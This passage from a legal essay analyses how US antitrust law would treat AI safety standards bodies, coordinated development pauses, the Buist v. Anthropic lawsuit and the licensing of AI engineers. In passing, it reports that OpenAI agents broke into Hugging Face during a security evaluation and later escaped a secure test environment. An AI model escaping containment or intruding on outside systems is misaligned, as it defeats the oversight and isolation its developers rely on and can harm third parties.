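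The *Eliason* test could help with dangers to outsiders, which an ethics canon handles worst because a court following the engineers' precedent does not count protecting outsiders as a justification. A court applying *Eliason* asks mainly whether the standards body treated manufacturers alike and acted reasonably, so the body may never have to separate benefits to buyers from benefits to others, such as the neighbours whom an electrical code also protects. A standard for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon might therefore survive a legal challenge where a professional boycott of the same model would not. The advantage is limited, because *Eliason* binds only courts in the Sixth Circuit and did not overrule the engineers' case. If a challenger proved serious harm to competition, the body would still need to show some benefit to buyers.

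### How competitors misused two standards bodies

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a professional body of individual engineers that also writes product standards, including an influential boiler code. This makes its experience particularly relevant to a future body of AI engineers. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades when Hydrolevel, a newcomer, won over an important customer with a version that had a time delay.

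A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who could answer it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee if he treated his reply as unofficial. The reply, on ASME letterhead, suggested that such a device might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

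The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, even though ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The volunteers had acted with ASME's apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably take their statements as ASME's own. The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and would have more reason to do so if it had to pay for the damage. The dissenters thought it unfair to impose triple damages on a non-profit body for the acts of volunteers who were trying to help someone else. A body of AI engineers would face the same risk, since many of the people best qualified to interpret its standards would work for the companies those standards affect.

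*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Most of it was steel, but a newer kind was plastic. The National Fire Protection Association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law, and in 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic tubing in more buildings. The steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, told them how to vote, and directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

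The association's board let the result stand because nobody had broken its rules. The steel producers then argued in court that influencing a code that governments copy was a form of lobbying, which the Sherman Act does not restrict. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body and the producers had an economic interest in its decision and had taken part in making it. According to Hovenkamp, the association later reversed its decision under the threat of antitrust liability, and the use of plastic tubing grew quickly.

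### The safeguards that courts look for

The Court explained in *Allied Tube* that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and the procedure keeps members with an interest in stifling competition from biasing the result. It did not give a complete list of procedures, but the abuses in these cases suggest five:

1. **Open membership.** Anyone whom a standard affects should be able to take part, because a body controlled by incumbents can set a test that suits their own products.
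2. **Balanced voting.** Open membership made it easy for the steel producers to pack the meeting. A body can limit this danger by giving makers, buyers, insurers and independent experts separate blocks of votes. If makers have only a third of the votes, recruiting 230 more of them does not increase their share.
3. **Expert reasons.** The body should publish the evidence for each requirement and for each refusal, so that the maker can answer it.
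4. **Appeals.** People with no stake in the product should hear a complaint. The same applies to official interpretations, since the ASME letter did its damage without any change to the code.
5. **Voluntary use.** Members should remain free to buy, sell and support products that do not conform.

The last safeguard limits how strict a standards body can be. In a footnote to *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court said that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face closer scrutiny than those who merely agree on its content, and cited *Radiant Burners*. Cloud companies that agreed to deny computing power to any model without a certificate would be the AI equivalent of the gas utilities in that case. If each company decided on its own after reading the test results, a plaintiff would first have to prove an agreement.

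### The 2004 Act

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives limited antitrust protection to organisations that develop voluntary consensus standards through a process that includes openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. If an organisation notifies the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the organisation, instead of three times that amount.

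Congress did not limit damages for the people and companies taking part. If a manufacturer lost $5 million because its rivals rigged a committee, a notified organisation would be liable for $5 million plus interest and costs, while the rivals could still owe $15 million. The Act also does not protect agreements to fix prices or divide markets, or exchanges of commercial information that the standard does not reasonably require. The government can still sue, and a court can still order an organisation to change its rules.

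The protection therefore suits a society like ASME better than it suits a group of AI companies. A professional body that wrote standards through an open process could limit its own exposure by filing a notice. If three developers wrote the rules among themselves, they would probably lack the balance of interests that the Act requires. Even if they worked through a balanced organisation, the protection would not cover them as participants.

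### Hovenkamp's case for a standards body

Hovenkamp proposed in September 2026 that a properly built standards organisation, possibly with government participation, should deal with dangerous AI. He thinks legislators have to satisfy too many interest groups and respond too slowly to changes in technology. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, believes that existing law, the courts or the FTC can handle dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp objects that such enforcement comes only after the harm. If it were enough, he argues, it would be hard to explain why the United States has so many bodies that set standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices. About 600 private standard-setting organisations operate in the country.

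He thinks a private, "naked" agreement among developers to restrain innovation is unlikely to work. The developers are competitors trying to maximise profit, so nobody can trust them to choose the pace of innovation that is best for the public. They would choose the most profitable pace, which he thinks would almost certainly be much slower. He allows that a powerful enough threat might persuade courts to accept such an agreement.

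A safety standard can delay a company as much as an agreement between competitors to pause releases, but it leaves the company more room to compete. Suppose two developers agree to release nothing for six months. If one of them fixes a dangerous fault in the first month, its customers still wait another five. Under a standard that forbids the fault, the same developer could release its model as soon as the model passed the test. It would have a strong incentive to solve the safety problem first, because its rival could not release a model until that model also passed.

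Hovenkamp goes further on enforcement, saying that participants may agree among themselves not to deploy or use a product identified as unsafe. He also notes that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that do not meet approved standards. The footnote in *Allied Tube* suggests caution. A joint promise not to deploy models that fail a standard is an agreement to enforce it, so the companies involved should expect closer scrutiny than *Eliason* alone would suggest. They would be safer if each publicly committed on its own to following the standard, and if insurers set their terms separately.

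His reason for distrusting a private pact also applies to a standards body run by the same companies. The companies could achieve the same delay by choosing a test that no new model will pass for six months. The proposal therefore depends on the safeguards, especially on whether people other than the leading developers have enough votes to reject such a test.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

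Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to plan a standards body of their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

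Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, though FINRA works under federal supervision and has legal protection that a purely private body would lack. The companies originally wanted federal oversight too. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

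The Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) lists four main functions for the Authority: supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specifying how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and setting qualifications for independent auditors. The Authority would also decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. The working group had not settled whether the Authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's testing centre already does some of this work, but some members of the group thought the centre's resources might be inadequate.

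The table compares the plan, as the press described it in late September, with the safeguards from the standards cases.

| Safeguard | Reported plan | What would help in court |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Undecided | Seats for smaller developers, customers and independent researchers |
| Balanced voting | No announced voting rules | A limit on the founders' share of the votes |
| Expert reasons | A panel of scientific advisers under discussion | Published evidence for each test and threshold |
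| Appeals | No announced procedure | A panel with no financial stake in any developer |
| Voluntary use | Enforcement powers not set out | Freedom for members to deal with developers that do not take part |

Money and staff could undermine the Authority's independence even if its voting rules are good. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, because large-scale testing requires expensive computing power and highly paid experts. The possible scientific advisers 李 names include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Hydrolevel* gives the Authority a good reason to keep anyone with such a connection out of decisions about a competitor's model, even if their judgement is excellent. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under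 White House control.

The White House has encouraged AI companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment that includes independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors policing one another was the problem in *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, so a court would probably find independent auditors more reassuring.

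Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023. It supports safety research, develops common practices and helps its members share information about risks. The Authority would be closer to a regulator, with a direct role in testing and evaluation. That role would make it more useful than the Forum if its tests were good, but biased tests could do more harm to competition. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

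Neither organisation is a professional body, because companies set them up and would follow their standards. An engineer who disagreed with a standard would have no individual vote and no licence to rely on. But ASME is a society of individuals that writes product standards, and AI engineers could do the same. They could publish a test for a dangerous fault without promising to refuse work on models that fail it. The standards cases would then give them a better defence than the cases on professional boycotts.

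Engineers could also contribute through auditing. Auditor qualifications are rules for people, even when a product standards body sets them. If the Authority accepted only auditors approved by the developers, it could exclude the strictest auditors and restrict competition in auditing. A professional body could examine auditors and discipline those who falsify results, and the Authority could accept its credential alongside others. This would make a code of ethics partly enforceable without requiring engineers at the leading companies to withhold their labour.

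Testing finished products would still miss some of the risks. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a security evaluation, and no customer was using them. A standard could require developers to isolate such tests from the internet. But it would govern a process inside the company, so its benefit to buyers would be harder to show than that of a test on a finished product. AISI plans to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

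### The cost to smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects that a few companies may write them, shut others out and protect themselves. 李 reports that some people in the industry have the same worry about the Authority, particularly on behalf of open-weight developers, which let the public download the numerical values that make up a trained model.

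Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Suppose every developer must pay $50 million for a test. A large developer with 100 million subscribers pays 50 cents per subscriber, while a small one with 2 million pays $25. If the small developer leaves the market and the large one can then charge each subscriber an extra dollar, the large developer gains $100 million, or $50 million after paying for the test, even if the test detects nothing. Unlike members of a price cartel, it doesn't have to cut its own output, so the strategy can be easier to sustain.

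A small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so requiring an expensive test for both is not necessarily a scheme to exclude rivals. It is more useful to examine whether a cheaper test would detect the same danger, and who pays. In the example, the two developers' tests cost $100 million in total. If they split this in proportion to their subscribers, each would pay about 98 cents per subscriber. The small developer's bill would fall to about $2 million, and the large one's would rise to about $98 million, almost as much as it hoped to gain from driving out its rival. A leading company that supported such a levy would have a good defence against the accusation that it backed the test out of self-interest.

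Shared specifications can also reduce the cost. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a separate effort, Appia, which will write open specifications that third parties can use to check whether AI systems meet international standards. One aim is to produce evidence that other organisations can reuse. If a small company builds a product on a model that someone has already tested, it may not need to repeat all the tests.

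A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can do none of these things once people have downloaded the weights. If a standard required every developer to be able to suspend a user, no open-weight model could pass, however harmless it was and however much its developer spent. The developer could plausibly argue under *Eliason* that the requirement was unreasonable, and that its competitors had written their own business model into a safety standard.

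Releasing the most capable models openly can be more dangerous than keeping them closed, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A fair standard would measure that danger directly, for example by testing how much help a capable attacker could get from a model after a month of trying to defeat its safeguards. Testers would try to modify an open-weight model, and to trick a closed one or get around its monitoring. A weak open-weight model might pass easily, and if a powerful one failed, its developer could check and challenge the reason.

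Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to face the Authority's first evaluations, though they may face later ones if their models reach its threshold. This spares them the initial cost but could leave them without a say while their competitors choose the threshold and the tests. If the founders want later entrants to accept the standard, and courts to defer to it, they would be wise to give those developers votes before the Authority writes its first rules.

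## Agreements to slow or pause development

In a coordinated pause, several developers agree to stop or slow development under shared conditions, and one may have to stop because of a fault in a rival's model. Under a safety standard, by contrast, a developer can release a model as soon as it passes the tests. A pause is the hardest kind of safety rule to defend under competition law, because competitors openly agree to withhold products, and courts usually condemn output restrictions per se.

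In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. In it, the institute said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead). The institute called for several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the checks were also meant to prevent anyone from using a slowdown to get ahead in secret.

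Appeals without such checks have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would.

### Why a working pause proves an agreement

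As Felstead points out, the central difficulty is that the features that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an agreement.

| Feature | Why a pause needs it | What a plaintiff could show with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each developer can expect its rivals to stop too | The rivals accepted a common limit on output |
| Notice | Everyone knows when to stop | They told one another about unreleased products |
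| Verification | Someone will discover cheating | They relied on one another to comply |
| Penalties | Cheating does not pay | They meant the promise to be binding |

Suppose that a developer secretly continues training during an agreed pause, gaining 10 for each month it does so and losing 30 when its rivals find out and resume work. It would lose 20 overall if inspectors visited every month, but gain 30 if they visited only after six months. A pause therefore needs frequent inspections, but an inspection schedule agreed among the companies would be strong evidence for a plaintiff in a competition case. Leaving the terms vague would make the evidence harder to find, but would also give the companies less reason to trust one another.

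### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the most detailed proposal in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead summarises its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure, and they too stop work on similar models and withhold related research.
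4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability while the developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

In the third step, developers coordinate the pause. Suppose a developer needs four months to repair a failed model. If it pauses alone, customers move to its rivals' newer models and it loses $100 million a month, or $400 million in total. If its rivals pause too, customers have little reason to move and it loses only $10 million a month, or $40 million in total. The developer then has much less to gain from hiding a failure or choosing an easy test. But it saves the $360 million because its customers cannot get a better model elsewhere, and a court would count that as harm to competition.

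The rivals could argue that models built in similar ways may share a danger that earlier tests missed. That would justify stopping long enough to run the new test on their own models. They would find it much harder to justify keeping a model off the market after it had passed, simply because the first developer had not finished its repairs. A narrower version of the scheme would let each company resume once its own model passed.

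Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to put the scheme into practice, and the legal risk depends heavily on which one developers choose.

| Version | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers promise nothing, but face public pressure to pause | Little concern if each really decides alone |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells it when to pause | More defensible than a pausing agreement, but still resembles a coordinated restraint |
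| Pausing agreement | Developers contract with one another to commission tests, share failures and pause | Considerable risk of per se condemnation |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | Compliance does not violate antitrust law |

The mutual auditor may not avoid the problem, even though no developer signs anything with a competitor. Each developer promises to stop when a competitor's model fails, and that promise makes little sense unless the competitors have promised the same. Courts have long been willing to infer an agreement in such circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form an unlawful conspiracy by accepting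 an invitation to take part in a common plan, even if they never discuss it with one another.

Felstead suggests exploring whether the auditor could act as a standard-setting body, since the 2004 Act guarantees rule-of-reason review for standards work. That status might protect the auditor's work on the tests if the auditor followed the open procedures the Act requires. It would be less likely to protect a promise to stop work on a model that had passed those tests.

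### The car makers and pollution control

In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four leading American car makers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* that they had agreed, from at least 1953, not to compete in developing and installing equipment to control air pollution. It also alleged that in 1961 they agreed to delay a device for reducing crankcase fumes. The government said they could have fitted the device to 1962 models nationwide, but delayed it until the 1963 models outside California.

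The case ended that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. The companies admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a ban on conspiring to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls. Since the government never proved its allegations at trial, the case is weak authority on what the law forbids, but it shows that the government was willing to treat an agreement about the pace of innovation as an antitrust violation, even without an agreement on car prices.

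AI developers could reply that the car makers were accused of delaying a safety measure, whereas a pause would delay dangerous capabilities until safety measures were ready. That difference matters to the public, but a court following the engineers' precedent might disregard it. The difference also depends on the agreement's terms. If developers agreed not to introduce a better safeguard before a certain date, they would be doing much the same thing the government accused the car makers of doing. For the same reason, Alaga and Schuett's limits on publishing research would need an exception for safety findings.

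Smog harmed people whether or not they had bought a car, and some of them sued after the decree. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that farmers could not claim damages for crops lost to smog, because their losses were outside the market in which the companies had allegedly restrained competition. Harm to outsiders from an alleged agreement therefore did not count under the law, just as the protection an agreement would give them does not count.

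### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026, in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. Appeals from that court go to the Ninth Circuit. The consumers pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes their objection to an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". According to Stan, they are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

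The consumers treat *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, as an offer. In it, Amodei wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) summarises the essay's three proposals as outside evaluators at every frontier developer, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied favourably the same day, which the consumers treat as acceptance. The consumers date the first signs of coordination to July, when senior employees signed the petition for a government-backed slowdown.

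Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The consumers answer that no agency has issued one and that Congress has passed no exemption. Stan reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. A day later, according to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that requesting a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that deciding not to wait proves intent. The first inference seems weak, since a careful company would ask about the law before agreeing to anything.

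The consumers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. According to the Associated Press, the consumers object to a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They therefore have to prove that the companies did more than share an opinion.

An agreement may be difficult to establish. An executive can endorse an essay without committing to act on it, and the public exchange contained none of the terms that Alaga and Schuett thought necessary: a test that would trigger a pause, a list of models to stop and a threshold for resuming work. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a claim that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said publicly that entering a neighbour's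 territory might be profitable but would not be right. The Court thought this was not enough, because each company had its own reasons not to expand.

AI companies can also have their own reasons to pause development. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Such an incident can explain a company's decision to pause without any promise from a rival.

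Other evidence favours the consumers. *Interstate Circuit* suggests that a public invitation followed by matching conduct can be enough to show an agreement, and Lehane's statement suggests that the companies had also talked privately. Anthropic's June essay may also hurt the company, because it said a pause would make sense if rivals paused too, which gives a court a reason to doubt that any later pause was an independent decision. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker, because Lehane did not name it among the companies working with OpenAI.

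The consumers' case is also weak on injury. They sued six days after the essay appeared, when they could hardly have lost much, and to recover damages they must show that the agreement delayed an improvement. Suppose an agreement delayed by three months an upgrade worth $5 a month to each subscriber. Each would lose $15, and ten million subscribers could claim $450 million after tripling. The consumers have a better chance of an injunction, which requires only a threatened loss. A judge could then forbid the companies to coordinate, though each could still slow down alone.

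The companies had not commented when the Associated Press reported the lawsuit the next day. As of early December 2026, neither a formal answer from them nor a ruling in the case (No. 3:26-cv-10693) had been widely reported. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. If Congress required that wait, it would be the fourth of Alaga and Schuett's versions, and the companies would not need to agree with one another.

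### The same pause in a professional code

Engineers might hope to avoid these problems by writing the pause into an ethics code. For example, a rule in the code could require members to stop work on any model similar to one that had failed a test at another company. The rule would have the same effect on customers as an agreement to pause, but the legal analysis would depend on who wrote it and whether members had to obey it.

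If engineers wrote the canon themselves and it bound only individuals, a plaintiff could not assume that their employers had agreed to anything. Unlike the lawyers who boycotted Washington's criminal courts, the engineers could say that they were not seeking higher pay. But they would still be agreeing to withhold their work, and their claim to be protecting buyers would fail for any model that had passed its own tests.

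The pause would probably collapse if employers dismissed everyone who obeyed the canon. It might hold if every leading employer let its engineers obey, but a plaintiff could then argue that the companies had adopted the canon as their own agreement. It would be safer to apply the canon only to the model that had failed, and to warn everyone else but leave each company to decide what to do.

A canon written by the employers' representatives would be harder to defend, because a judge who followed the Sealy case would probably treat it as an agreement between the companies to pause. The canon might also add to the companies' legal risk. If it threatened to expel engineers who joined a developer that had not paused, the companies would be restricting competition for staff as well as customers, and using the profession to punish a rival.

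A canon that only recommended a pause would be the easiest to defend, as the eye surgeons' case suggests. But the 2023 letter was also only a recommendation, and no developer paused in response. If leading companies did follow such advice, they would need to show that each had decided independently. The body could help by publishing its evidence to everyone at once and by not collecting promises from companies. *Interstate Circuit* would be a much closer precedent if the body wrote privately to four developers, told each that the others had received the same letter, and asked them all to stop on the same day.

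A canon could make a single company's pause more believable by forbidding its engineers to help it deceive the public about whether it had stopped training a model. Rivals might then decide to pause too. Amodei proposed a similar role for outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors. Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, since they would work beside much better-paid employees and might hope to join them. Karpf argues that bank supervisors can do a similar job because the government requires banks to admit them.

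A canon about honesty would not require anyone to stop work, and courts have let professions discipline members for deception. A plaintiff could still argue that the canon helped competitors coordinate, particularly if members told one another about unreleased products or future launch dates. The canon should therefore cover only statements a company has already made in public, so that an engineer can say one is false without disclosing the company's plans.

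## Licensing AI engineers by law

A rule that engineers could not lawfully adopt among themselves may be lawful if a state imposes it. The Sherman Act applies to private agreements and leaves states free to restrict competition for reasons that a court would not accept from a professional body. This matters most for dangers to people who never buy an AI product. A state can license engineers to protect them, and if the licence meets the conditions for immunity, a court hearing an antitrust case will not consider whether it was wise.

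### Raisins, wine and tooth whitening

This protection, known as state-action immunity, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Brown* (1943). The case concerned a state programme for the 1940 raisin crop in an area of California that produced nearly all the raisins Americans ate. Growers could sell only 30% of their standard raisins through ordinary channels, and a committee controlled the rest. The price rose from $45 a ton to at least $55. The Court assumed that growers who arranged this among themselves would have broken the Sherman Act, but it upheld the programme because the legislature had commanded it and a state commission had approved it after a public hearing. The Court added that a state cannot give people immunity simply by authorising them to break the Act.

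The U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc* (1980) turned that limit into a test. California made wine wholesalers charge the prices that producers had set or wholesalers had posted. The state charged Midcal, a distributor, with selling 27 cases below the set price, and Midcal challenged the scheme. The Court held that a restraint has immunity only if it meets two conditions:

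1. The state has clearly articulated the restraint and affirmatively expressed it as state policy.
2. The state actively supervises the policy.

California's law was clear enough, but the state enforced whatever prices the trade chose and never checked whether they were reasonable. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

Practitioners often run the boards that license their own occupation. The U.S. Supreme Court considered one such board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). By law, six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state earned substantial fees from whitening teeth, but by 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers. The dental statute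 did not mention whitening, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters telling non-dentist providers and manufacturers of whitening products to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling the providers, and non-dentists stopped offering the service.

The FTC found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. It rejected the board's safety defence because ample evidence showed that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board claimed immunity as a state agency, but six of the nine justices disagreed. A board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it, because even honest practitioners may confuse their own interests with the public's. North Carolina had not supervised its board. A formal rule on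 whitening would have gone to a state commission for review, but the board had sent letters instead.

### What an AI licensing board would need

After the decision, staff at the FTC (2015) published guidance for state boards. A state can avoid conflict with antitrust law by making a board purely advisory, or by appointing only people with no financial interest in the occupation. Neither option suits AI very well. An advisory board cannot take away a licence, and many of the people who best understand frontier models are paid to build them. If engineers held real power on the board, the state would need to provide:

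1. a statute that clearly intends to limit competition, for example by forbidding unlicensed people to train models for sale (a general instruction to promote safe AI would leave too much open);
2. a supervisor who does not work in the industry and who examines the substance of each restrictive decision as well as the procedure behind it;
3. power for the supervisor to veto or change the decision;
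4. an actual decision by the supervisor before the restriction takes effect, since an unused power to intervene does not count; and
5. enough evidence for the supervisor to judge the matter, from sources such as public hearings, market data and studies.

Giving outsiders a majority may not remove the need for state supervision. The FTC's staff imagined a board of four outsiders and three electricians on which new rules need five votes. No rule can pass without at least one electrician's vote, so the electricians have a veto and the state must supervise. The state may also have to supervise if the outsiders routinely defer to the practitioners, which would be a serious risk on a subject as technical as AI. An engineer who took leave from a developer to serve on the board would still count as a practitioner. University researchers might not, if the law let them work without a licence and they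 did no other work that the board regulated.

A board without immunity can still win its case. The staff thought that suspending one electrician for poor work, in a market with several hundred, would probably not harm competition unreasonably. An unsupervised AI board could probably discipline a careless engineer for the same reason. It would be much more likely to lose if it refused licences to everyone who worked on open-weight models.

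### The federal route

State-action immunity protects the policies of states, so a private body that Congress set up to license engineers would need some other protection from antitrust law. Congress could write an exemption into the licensing law. If it doesn't, courts ask whether antitrust law can still apply alongside federal regulation of the industry. Most of the cases concern finance, where FINRA regulates brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

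FINRA is formally a private non-profit corporation, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains, but the SEC can approve, alter or veto its rules. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the two divide the work. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine or bar them from the business. Every brokerage firm has to join. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need public comment and SEC approval first. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

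The U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows why the SEC's role matters. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to firms that belonged to the exchange. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines and repeatedly refused to tell Silver why. Without a special justification, this was a group boycott and illegal per se. The exchange pointed out that a 1934 federal statute required it to regulate its members. The Court replied that the statute displaced antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the statute work. The SEC could ask the exchange to change a rule, but it could not review how the exchange applied its rules to a particular dealer, so an antitrust court had to guard against abuse. The Court added in a footnote that the case would have been different if the SEC had been able to review the decision,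 as it could with disciplinary decisions by FINRA's predecessor.

In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed the exchange's fixed commission rates. Such rates would normally be illegal per se, but the SEC had been actively supervising them. In *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), the Court barred an antitrust suit by investors who had bought newly issued securities. The law firm Foley & Lardner lists the four factors that decided the case. The table applies them to FINRA and to a private AI body that copied FINRA's rulebook but had no government supervisor.

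| Factor | FINRA | Unsupervised AI body |
|---|---|---|
| An agency has authority to supervise the conduct | The SEC has it | No agency has it |
| The agency uses that authority | The SEC reviews rules and hears appeals | No supervision takes place |
| Antitrust law could conflict with the agency's requirements | A court might forbid what the SEC had approved | There are no such requirements |
| The conduct lies squarely within the area the law regulates | Securities law covers brokers' conduct | No statute assigns the area to the body |

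An unsupervised body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would therefore have to defend its rules as an ordinary agreement among competitors. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favours self-regulation, likewise treats antitrust as the main legal limit on it. Even a supervised AI body would be unwise to rely on securities law cases. A later essay, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), asks Congress for an express antitrust exception for safety coordination.

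The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving private parties coercive power without government supervision. An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute discusses FINRA's attempt to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. A federal appeals court concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A private body that revoked engineers' licences would invite the same objection, so revocations should probably wait for a government agency's review. Self-regulation would then lose some of the speed that makes it attractive. According to the essay, the SEC began in 1934 with mostly reserve powers and gradually took much more control.

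### Sharma's licensing plan

Sharma offers the most detailed plan for licensing AI engineers. Congress would create a federal board to license them, as federal agencies already license pilots and nuclear reactor operators. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Laboratory researchers and open-source contributors would be exempt, just as a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

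The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Sharma is sure training a model should count, thinks configuring one probably should, and leaves open whether compiling training data or testing the model should. The board could create several grades of licence, or later open some tasks to unlicensed people, as medicine has done with nurse practitioners.

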